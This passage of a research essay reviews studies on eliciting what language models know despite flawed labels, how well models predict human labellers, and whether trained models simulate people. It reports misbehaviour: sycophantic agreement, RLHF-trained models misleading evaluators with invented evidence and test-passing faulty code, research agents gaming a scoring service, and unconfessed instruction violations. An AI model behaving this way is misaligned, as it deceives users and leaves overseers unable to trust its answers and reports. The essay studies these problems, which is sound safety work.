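Other properties besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation. Suppose the question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 12. A probe for "the professor agrees" would give 1 to one version and 0 to the other, for a loss of exactly zero. So would a probe for "a labeller would believe this", as long as the labeller never accepted both a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that, in practice, the method can end up detecting whether a statement matches the opinion of a character in the prompt, or whether the text contains an irrelevant extra word.

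In the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions. The method's main attraction is that it can use all the questions, because it needs no labels. Even so, it seldom switched to tracking the answer the model was about to output.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by asking more of the labels. Their method searches for a set of labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$ for the examples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that scores highly on

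$$\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all the other labels})-I.$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between predictability and consistency. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

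This gave 77.0% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. It gave 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. The TruthfulQA result is especially relevant because popular misconceptions also form a fairly coherent set of answers, and the search found the true answers instead. However, the models may have seen the test questions in earlier training, which the researchers couldn't check.

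The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it predicted their preferences no better than chance. Its success therefore depends on truth being more prominent than rival concepts.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They added a remark that a professor favoured one of the solutions, but chose the favoured solution at random, so the remark gave no information about which was right. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

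Their results with political statements were worse. When they asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The methods included a probe trained with correct labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, so correct labels alone were not enough. Combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones helped only partly, as did averaging many probes.

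They also tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, a setup that resembles a vault where tampering is rare. On the ranking score used for the quirky models, the probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. No other method scored above 0.75.

These tests used fairly small models and covered probes and prompts, but not methods that retrain the whole model. They also didn't test Wen, Ankner and colleagues' search method, only a related one that takes less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. Still, the professor's remark did much less damage than the supervisor's answer did in the 2023 experiment, where almost the whole gain vanished. The obvious difference is that the 2023 training rewarded the student for agreeing with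 the stated answer, while Canavan and colleagues' experiment didn't reward agreement with the professor.

### Better methods and human labellers

The share of the gap that researchers can recover has risen quickly since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers first spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents recovered 97% on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, at a cost of about $18,000.

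One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels. This uses a model of the supervisor's mistakes on the student's side to remove them, whereas the usual worry is that the student will copy them. Christiano and colleagues' proposed critic relies on the same idea.

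The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct answers, which nobody could do in the real problem. Some agents exploited this by picking lucky random seeds or working out hidden labels. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions that the agents hadn't used in their search. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise.

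*Trust Functions* (2026) deals with bad labels more directly, by training a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is correct. The student is then trained only on the labels the network predicts are correct. Developers can't read a human labeller's internal activity. They could ask how sure the labeller is, but Burns and colleagues found that keeping only a supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping when accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

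Few of these experiments have used human labels, and those that did weren't designed to detect simulation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared their search method with training on people's judgments of which chatbot reply was better. Their method scored higher, but the correct answer was defined as the majority view of four people. The test therefore penalised one person's idiosyncrasies but would have missed a mistake that most people share.

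In their other comparison, the model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. It could reach about 80% accuracy, while five human annotators managed 60%. The model did not show its full ability when given people's labels as examples, but those labels were right only 53.8% of the time, so the noise may have confused it. To find out whether it had adopted people's stereotypes, the researchers would have had to check whether it made the same mistakes as the annotators.

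I think the experiments justify limited optimism. Training often brings out what a model knows despite flawed labels, but it does so much less, or not at all, when the supervisor's answers are easy to reproduce. Most of the encouraging results come from supervisors that the student model had no practice in predicting, such as a small language model or AlexNet. Human labellers are probably easier to predict than these, but harder than a supervisor whose answer is printed in the question. Burns and colleagues suggested having children of about eight or nine label data for the strongest available models, which would give the student model human mistakes to copy while leaving adults able to check the answers. The main measurement would be the share of the children's common mistakes that the student model repeats, and whether that share rises or falls as student models get larger.

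## How well models predict what people would say

Human labellers are much harder to copy when a simulator has to predict where one labeller will make mistakes than when it only has to predict what most people think. The versions of the argument for human simulation differ in how well the model must be able to predict labellers.

| Level | Example in the vault | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|---|
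| Common opinion | Most people assume a camera shows what is in front of it | General-knowledge questions, where labellers have nothing to look at |
| A group's answers | Insurance assessors suspect theft more often than the public does | The same questions, if labellers' views differ from the public's |
| One labeller's answer given specific evidence | After watching this clip, this labeller says "safe" | Perfect labels, with a training method that happens to favour the simulator |
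| That labeller's mistakes | This labeller will overlook a reflection in the glass | Labels with predictable mistakes |

The argument from perfect labels requires only an easy form of the third level, because attentive viewers agree about clear clips and a simulator gains nothing by telling labellers apart. The argument from label errors requires the fourth level, unless most labellers make the same mistake. A strategic deceiver also has to predict the labeller well on the questions where it lies, while a simulator isn't penalised for predicting badly on those questions.

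### Common opinion and group answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked 45 language models to predict how large groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, which covered political opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and factual puzzles. Let $P$ be the shares of people who chose each option, $Q$ the shares the model predicted, and $U$ equal shares for every option. The score is roughly

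$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose 80% of people call a clip safe and 20% call it suspicious. Equal shares are 30 points off. A model that predicts 65% and 35% is 15 points off, so it scores 50.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. Larger models generally scored higher, and across eight models the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on a test of broad knowledge. Newer models therefore probably do better than these, which date from early 2025 or before. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

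The average score probably understates how well a simulator would do in honesty training, because developers choose questions that people answer with confidence. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed and lowered them where opinion was most divided. But high scores on questions where people agree don't show that a model can simulate them. People who agree are often right, so the model can do well by giving the correct answer and assuming that everyone else would too.

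Models predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of the whole population. On questions chosen because groups disagreed about them, five leading models' scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points when Hu and colleagues asked about a specific group. The average drop was 9.9 points when the group was defined by level of religious practice and 1.2 when it was defined by gender. On questions about conspiracy theories, even the best models often did worse than a guess that split people equally among the possible answers. Models were therefore weak where popular belief differs from the truth, though this may partly reflect training that discourages them from voicing such views.

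### One person's answer

Models are poor at predicting individuals' answers from a few facts about them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *SocioBench* that models were 30–40% accurate when simulating individual respondents to an international social survey. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models answering as people with a given demographic profile were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

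Digital twins, which are models given a long record of one person's earlier answers, do better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a set of twins, built from more than 500 answers per person, that predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy. This made them 87.7% as accurate as the same people answering a second time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 83% for twins built from interviews, or 86% with survey answers added. Demographic details alone reached 74%, so most of this accuracy comes from knowing what people of a certain kind tend to say. For choices in economic games, the twins reached 66%.

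A stricter test is whether digital twins' answers reflect the differences between people. For each question, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) correlated the twins' answers with those of their human counterparts. The correlation was modest, though higher than the 0.145 for simpler personas.

Opinion surveys are also an imperfect guide to labelling, because a labeller's verdict on a clip depends on what the clip shows. Psychology experiments are closer to labelling. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a version of the language model Llama 3.1 on over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose choices were not in the training data. For each decision, Centaur's input included the instructions, what the person was shown and the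 person's earlier choices.

Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialist models from psychology. It beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. It also improved on Llama in a logical reasoning test unlike anything in its training, but there it assigned people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 19%, compared with Llama's 15%. This test is one of the closest to labelling among the tasks Binz and colleagues describe, because its questions have right answers that people sometimes miss.

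Critics suspected that Centaur mostly continued patterns in each person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. When they replaced what participants saw and the feedback participants received with generic placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The models must therefore have been using the content of the task, as a simulator in the vault would need to use the content of the footage.

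Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly mattered for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was nearly nine times as wide, and larger models clearly did better. Honesty training resembles the familiar case, because similar labellers answer similar questions throughout. A fairly small model might therefore learn to predict its labellers from the labels alone, and still predict them badly once the questions change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) similarly reports that rewording moral scenarios changed people's answers in ways that models, including Centaur, did not consistently match.

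Training a model to be an assistant seems to make it worse at predicting people's responses. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection of experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Models trained to follow instructions, reason or process images predicted people slightly but consistently less well than the text predictors they started from. The gap was larger in newer generations of models, even though the underlying text predictors kept improving. Adding participants' age, nationality, education and similar details made practically no difference.

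This seems to conflict with the SimBench result that large instruction-tuned models beat plain text predictors, but the two tests measure different things. SimBench lets assistants state percentages for a whole group, and much of their advantage comes from questions on which people agree. Binz and colleagues measure the probability a model gives to each person's actual response. Assistant training may also hide an ability without removing it. Centaur shows that further training on human answers can improve prediction even on new tasks, and honesty training also trains models on human answers.

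*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) used 15 algorithms to predict the ratings of individual annotators, who judge text as labellers do. The 46 datasets covered matters such as whether a comment is hateful or polite. The algorithms did worse on annotators who often disagreed with the others, and annotators who had supplied more ratings were not significantly easier to predict. The algorithms seem to capture what annotators have in common better than how an individual differs. None of them was a language model asked to predict ratings directly, an approach that had brought no improvement in preliminary tests.

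*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict users' reactions to a chatbot's answers. One task was to predict whether the user's next message would criticise the answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 79 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed criticisms and false alarms. Predicting criticism every time would have scored about 54. Gemini's predictions of users' satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.49 with the reference ratings. But Gemini had inferred those reference ratings from the conversations, without ratings from the users, and it also judged which simulated replies counted as criticism, so its scores may be too favourable.

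It is easier for a model to sound like a person than to predict what that person will say. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model on everyday conversations. Two annotators compared 100 of its replies with the real ones and preferred the model's 49.75% of the time, up from 36.5% before training. The model's replies were often plausible but differed from what the person had said. In one conversation, a mother looks at her child's rash and offers to take the child to the doctor. In the model's version, she promises to phone the doctor and stay at home.

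Gandhi and colleagues also tried rewarding the model when an AI judge rated its reply as close to the real one. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model became much worse at predicting real replies and never won a comparison. It had learned to write long, overly accommodating answers that the judge rated highly. So honesty training with an AI judge could produce a simulator of the judge instead of a human simulator.

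### Keeping beliefs apart from facts

Besides guessing accurately about people, a simulator has to keep what a labeller would believe separate from what it has worked out itself, or its own conclusions will influence its answers. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories, in which something changes while a character isn't looking.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave such stories to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In one story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The barista sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could identify what was really in the jug. Probes on most heads could not identify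 what the barista believed was in it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy.

They then tested whether the model used this information. Without intervention, it answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 33% when it was false. Shifting the model's internal activity towards "the character believes something false" raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% and lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%. The model had therefore represented the character's belief more reliably than its answers suggested. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that these representations improve with model size and instruction tuning. Representations of others' beliefs remain sensitive to small changes in wording, while representations of the facts are fairly stable.

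Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models switch between reporting what someone believes and reporting what is true. They told a model that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red, then asked about Anna's belief or about the cup. The model stored each colour in a form that did not mark it as a belief or a fact. A separate part of its activity determined which colour it reported when it answered. The researchers could switch the answer between Anna's colour and the real one by changing only that part.

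In a related task, Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. All three models with 7 billion parameters that Steele and colleagues tested could say what Carol thinks, whichever order the events came in. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not do so reliably. So in simple stories, even models with 7 billion parameters can work out what someone would conclude from what they saw. This is a simple version of the ability that the argument from perfect labels requires.

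The switch is especially relevant to weight sharing, in which the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. If a model already represents both the facts and the viewer's belief, honesty training may only have to determine which of the two the reporter outputs. The translator could then add as little to the model as the simulator does, at least when the facts can be put into human words. In these experiments they always could be, because the text stated them. The models didn't have to infer a theft from footage, and the person whose belief mattered was a character in the story, not someone who would grade the answer.

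*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) gives a reason not to treat such results as evidence of a special model of minds. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the paper identifies a set of attention heads that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Mostly the same heads respond when a photograph is out of date, or when a copied list in a computer program keeps its old values after the original changes. A signal taken from questions about photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs at least as strongly as one taken from questions about beliefs. Later heads then looked up either the old value or the current one.

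Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also does some processing specific to beliefs. But a simulator may not need any for the vault, where a false video feed is a record that no longer matches the world. To predict what a viewer who trusts the feed would say, the simulator would only need to track what the feed shows. Predicting a sceptical viewer, or one who notices only some details, would take more modelling. The mechanism can also be fragile. In earlier work that Sahin and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on false-belief stories designed to be difficult, though adults sometimes fail altered versions of these tests too.

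### Predicting people's mistakes

Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting someone's mistake is usually harder than making it, because the predictor has to know the person well enough to tell which mistake is coming. Language models learn by predicting human text, including its mistakes, so training keeps rewarding this skill even after they write as well as people. Several readers objected that the difficulty of a task reveals little about what a model trained on it can do. The essay explains why more capable models might keep getting better at predicting mistakes, but whether they do has to be measured.

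The most detailed measurements concern school pupils. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models a pupil's record of at least 50 mathematics problems and asked for the pupil's exact answer to the next one. Each model made about 27,000 predictions, covering 500 pupils. The models predicted the exact answer 35.5–44.3% of the time overall, but only 3.7–13.5% of the time when the pupil's answer was wrong. Longer records, up to 400 problems, didn't consistently improve accuracy. The models tended to predict success, and one correctly predicted 85.4% of pupils' successes but only 12.6% of their failures.

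Shared mistakes were easier to predict. When Worden and colleagues asked models which wrong option pupils chose most often, the best accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 35.8% for guessing. This accuracy could be of some use for predictable label errors, but it is closer to that of the weak predictor in the earlier break-even calculation than to that of the strong one.

Worden and colleagues gave the models no training on pupils' answers, whereas honesty training would provide many examples of labellers' answers. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, show that training can help. They generated examples that paired wrong answers with the misconceptions behind them. Models trained on these examples became better at giving the wrong answer that a stated misconception leads to, and at inferring the misconception from a wrong answer. But a simulator in honesty training would have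 to discover the misconception without being told, and then predict when it would mislead the labeller.

### A stronger model imitating a weaker one

Older AI models are convenient stand-ins for labellers because researchers can ask them as many questions as they like. In 2026, an independent researcher spent a day testing whether newer models could reproduce older models' mistakes. GPT-4o had chosen a wrong option on 105 multiple-choice mathematics problems. GPT 5.4, answering normally, chose the same wrong option on 24 of them. When the researcher asked it to consider what errors GPT-4o was likely to make and then answer as GPT-4o, it chose the same wrong option on 52.

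A model that deliberately picked one of the three wrong options on each problem at random would match about 35. So GPT 5.4 could apparently predict, to some extent, which wrong answers were tempting. It answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a monitor would have had no reasoning to read.

GPT 5.4 was much less able to imitate GPT-4o in particular. The researcher kept the problem and instructions the same and changed only the name of the model to imitate. On 211 problems where the two named models had given different answers, GPT 5.4 gave the same answer under both names 197 times (93.4%). Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 202 of 209 (96.6%). The researcher concluded that GPT 5.4 was imitating a level of ability rather than a particular model. This resembles the findings on people, where models predict what a group has in common far better than what distinguishes its members.

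Telling models to predict errors did not always work. Opus predicted that the older model would solve nearly all the mathematics problems, and then gave the right answers. It may have been able to predict the mistakes but unwilling to answer wrongly, since it matched some of the older models' errors on a set of factual questions. Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model, became less confident when told to imitate the older model, but the share of problems on which their answers agreed rose only from 56.0% to 56.2%.

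The experiment is weak evidence about honesty training in either direction. The researcher only prompted GPT 5.4, and training it on thousands of GPT-4o's answers might have taught it that model's particular habits. But GPT 5.4 may already have been trained on a lot of GPT-4o's writing, and few labellers will have left as much text. The headline count covers only problems that GPT-4o got wrong, and a reader pointed out that the instruction might also have made GPT 5.4 give wrong answers where GPT-4o was right. The targets were also models, whose mistakes may follow different patterns from people's.

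A direct test would use human labellers and questions with known answers. Researchers would train a model on the labels, then check whether it could predict which new questions the same labellers get wrong and what wrong answers they give. They would have to count false alarms and compare the model with a simple rule based on question difficulty. The model would also have to know the correct answers. None of these studies meets all these conditions. On present evidence, models can predict common mistakes somewhat better than chance and one person's mistakes only poorly, but nobody has measured how much training on that person's labels would change this.

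## Signs of human simulation in trained models

Chatbots repeat popular myths, agree with users who are wrong and write persuasive defences of bad answers. Any of these could mean that human simulation has already appeared, but each has other possible causes.

### A test for human simulation

A false answer counts as human simulation if testers can show that the model has the right answer available, and if its reply changes with what the labeller can see or believes while the facts stay the same. In the vault, a tester could run the same theft twice, out of view of the first camera, and turn on a second camera that shows the theft in only one of the runs. A direct translator would report the theft both times, while a human simulator would report it only when the second camera is on.

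Testers usually show that a model knows the answer by asking the question when nobody has expressed a view, or by reading the answer from the model's internal activity. Asking works only if the belief the model attributes to the labeller is different when someone has expressed a view and when nobody has. A thorough simulator that expects the labeller to be wrong in both cases will give the same wrong answer to the neutral question.

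| Explanation for a false answer | Does the model know the right answer? | What would change its reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | Better information or more ability |
| Imitation of web text | Perhaps | A prompt that looks like a different kind of document |
| Seeking approval | Perhaps | What the person would like to hear |
| Strategic deception | Yes | What the model stands to gain from a falsehood |
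| Human simulation | Yes | What the labeller could see or believes |

Approval-seeking is the hardest behavior to tell apart from human simulation, because people tend to approve of answers they believe. The two differ when someone wants to hear something they don't believe. If a novelist privately thinks her draft is poor but hopes for praise, a model that seeks her approval will praise the draft, while one that simulates her beliefs will call it poor.

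A model may also change its answer honestly. A person's opinion is some evidence about the facts, so a model that was only 55% sure of an answer could reasonably drop it when an expert disagrees.

### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of them. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest gave the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

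The scoring may explain part of this trend, since noncommittal answers such as "no comment" count as truthful and larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between true and false answers, and they did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception. Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that larger models are better at predicting web text, including the myths in it.

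This is imitation of web text, because the GPT models had learned only to predict text and had no labeller whose approval could have shaped their answers. Lin and colleagues also say it was hard to decide whether a model "knew" an answer it didn't give. Changing the prompt greatly affected GPT-3's truthfulness, which makes sense if the model was continuing the kind of document the prompt resembled.

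Newer models do much better. The models that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained in 2025 were over 90% accurate, but they only had to tell true answers from false ones. Laboratories now also test whether models accept a false assumption built into a question. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model handled 80.0% of such questions honestly, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier model.

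### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated view whether or not it is right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found it to be widespread in the five AI assistants they studied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the study's focus as replies that match users' views, give way to users' claims about facts or repeat users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also found that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply, as did the models that developers train to predict people's preferences. Training on human judgments can therefore encourage sycophancy.

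In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

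The GPT-4o case looks like approval-seeking. Much of the behaviour concerned users' feelings and plans, and OpenAI didn't report whether the model had learned the correct information when it endorsed something false. But the case shows how a fault that pleases raters can get past a review that relies on similar ratings.

*Questions the model can answer*

The closest match to the test is an experiment by Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and medicine, and kept only those whose answers a model clearly knew. The model had to answer correctly when nobody offered an opinion, and again after the researchers swapped the letters or the texts of the options. They then added a sentence in which the user names a wrong option as the answer.

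Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion on 32.8% of the questions it could answer correctly. Each question had three wrong options, so a wrong opinion chosen at random would change between 11% and 33% of the answers. In another version, the user rejected a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative. This changed 38.6% of Llama's answers but only 0.8% of those from Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size.

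Chen and colleagues also found that, in Llama, the user's opinion began to influence the outcome around layer 12, while the model retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onwards. The parts of the model that retrieve answers then mostly carried the wrong option. This resembles a human simulator, which can answer without looking up the truth.

In the earlier layers, the opinion left mostly a pointer to the option the user had named. When the researchers moved this signal into an unrelated question, it had only about a fifth of the effect of moving a retrieved answer. So the model was probably using a belief the user had already stated, whereas a human simulator in the vault would have to infer the labeller's belief from the footage.

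Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found more direct signs of knowledge in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement by itself and when a user asserted it. Switching these heads off in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy only went from 69% to 70%. The accuracy check is less informative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% before and after, about the same as guessing on true-or-false questions.

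Chen and colleagues found heads with the opposite effect. Switching them off made the model less sycophantic. They suggest that Pandey's heads reflect whether a statement is true, while the heads they found carry the user's opinion. If so, a model can have information about both, and its reply depends on which has more influence. Further training can shift that balance. When Meta updated the training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell tenfold, although the heads Pandey identified remained.

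*Where the agreement comes from*

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters developed most of their sycophancy before being trained on people's preferences. This suggests that models don't agree with people only because raters reward agreement. The researchers tested each model after it had learned to predict text, after it had learned from example replies, and after preference training. By the end of the example stage, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

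The results also depended on the kind of sycophancy. When users disputed a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, the text predictors gave way 59–78% of the time and the finished models 43–68%, so training made the models less likely to give way on facts. On personal advice, the share of sycophantic replies rose from 41–53% to 74–87% after training. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another model. On one group of topics that were mostly matters of taste, such as cats or dogs, the model agreed with 93.2% of the statements it was given, even though they took opposite sides. On topics with firm facts, it agreed with under 6% of false statements.

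These findings weaken the case for blaming approval-seeking alone, but they don't rule out approval-seeking as a cause. The example replies may already reflect it, since developers often take them from existing models, and the GPT-4o update shows that a reward based on users' ratings can make sycophancy worse. The comparison by Chen and colleagues also suggests that later training contributes. The heads that carry the user's opinion already existed in Llama before it was trained as an assistant, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect afterwards.

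Honest changes of mind may also explain some of the agreement, particularly when users cite sources. But Yang and colleagues cite Atwell and colleagues, who argue that reasonable updating on the user's opinion doesn't fully explain sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a test of longer conversations, separates acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim, and only the endorsement could be human simulation.

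*Changing the evaluator*

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy by changing the description of the evaluator, whereas sycophancy tests usually change what the user says. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was right. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave a larger reward for approving wrong answers. The researchers then tested the model with an evaluator described as not suggestible at all, a description that never appeared in training.

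Models trained without the description of the evaluator wrongly approved the user's answer on 47.9% of problems. With the description, the average fell to 21.6%, and it rose when the researchers described a more permissive evaluator. The sums were equally easy in every case, so in this experiment the description changed the model's answers about facts it could work out. However, three of the nine training runs failed, and those models stayed sycophantic regardless of the description.

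Harris and colleagues built this dependence deliberately, as a possible way to get more accurate answers by describing a better evaluator. Their result shows that training can produce a model whose answers follow the evaluator, but not that ordinary honesty training does so. The description also covered what the evaluator would reward, so approval-seeking explains the result as well as simulating the evaluator's beliefs does.

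### Persuading the evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to spot. They wanted the effect to arise from normal training, whereas earlier researchers had often induced it deliberately. For example, Sharma and colleagues prompted the model to deceive in their human studies.

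In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and didn't tell evaluators whether the model had produced an answer or program before or after training.

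For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
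|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. In the worst case, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One program did so while passing only 26.8% of the full test set. A faulty program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

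Wen and colleagues also trained with a reward for actual correctness, and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. The answers became more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted grew much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the model's arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because the reward covered only the choice of answer. This is good evidence that faults in the reward caused most of the misleading behaviour, as one would expect from the argument about label errors.

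This isn't evidence that the models knew the right answers. They had only 7 billion parameters, the tasks were hard, and a model can learn to argue well for an answer when it has no better one. A probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in another model did little better than chance on these models. They may have had no internal sign that their answers were wrong, or the probe may have missed it.

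The experiment also didn't vary what evaluators could see while keeping the answer fixed. These models wrote the arguments and programs that people judged, whereas a reporter in the vault can't alter the footage. The models learned to change what evaluators believed, and they could have learned this by trial and error without predicting any particular evaluator's conclusion.

### What laboratories train and measure

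OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from everything else that developers reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" that covers which instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed them and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the main answer.

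Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved 20% of the time, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

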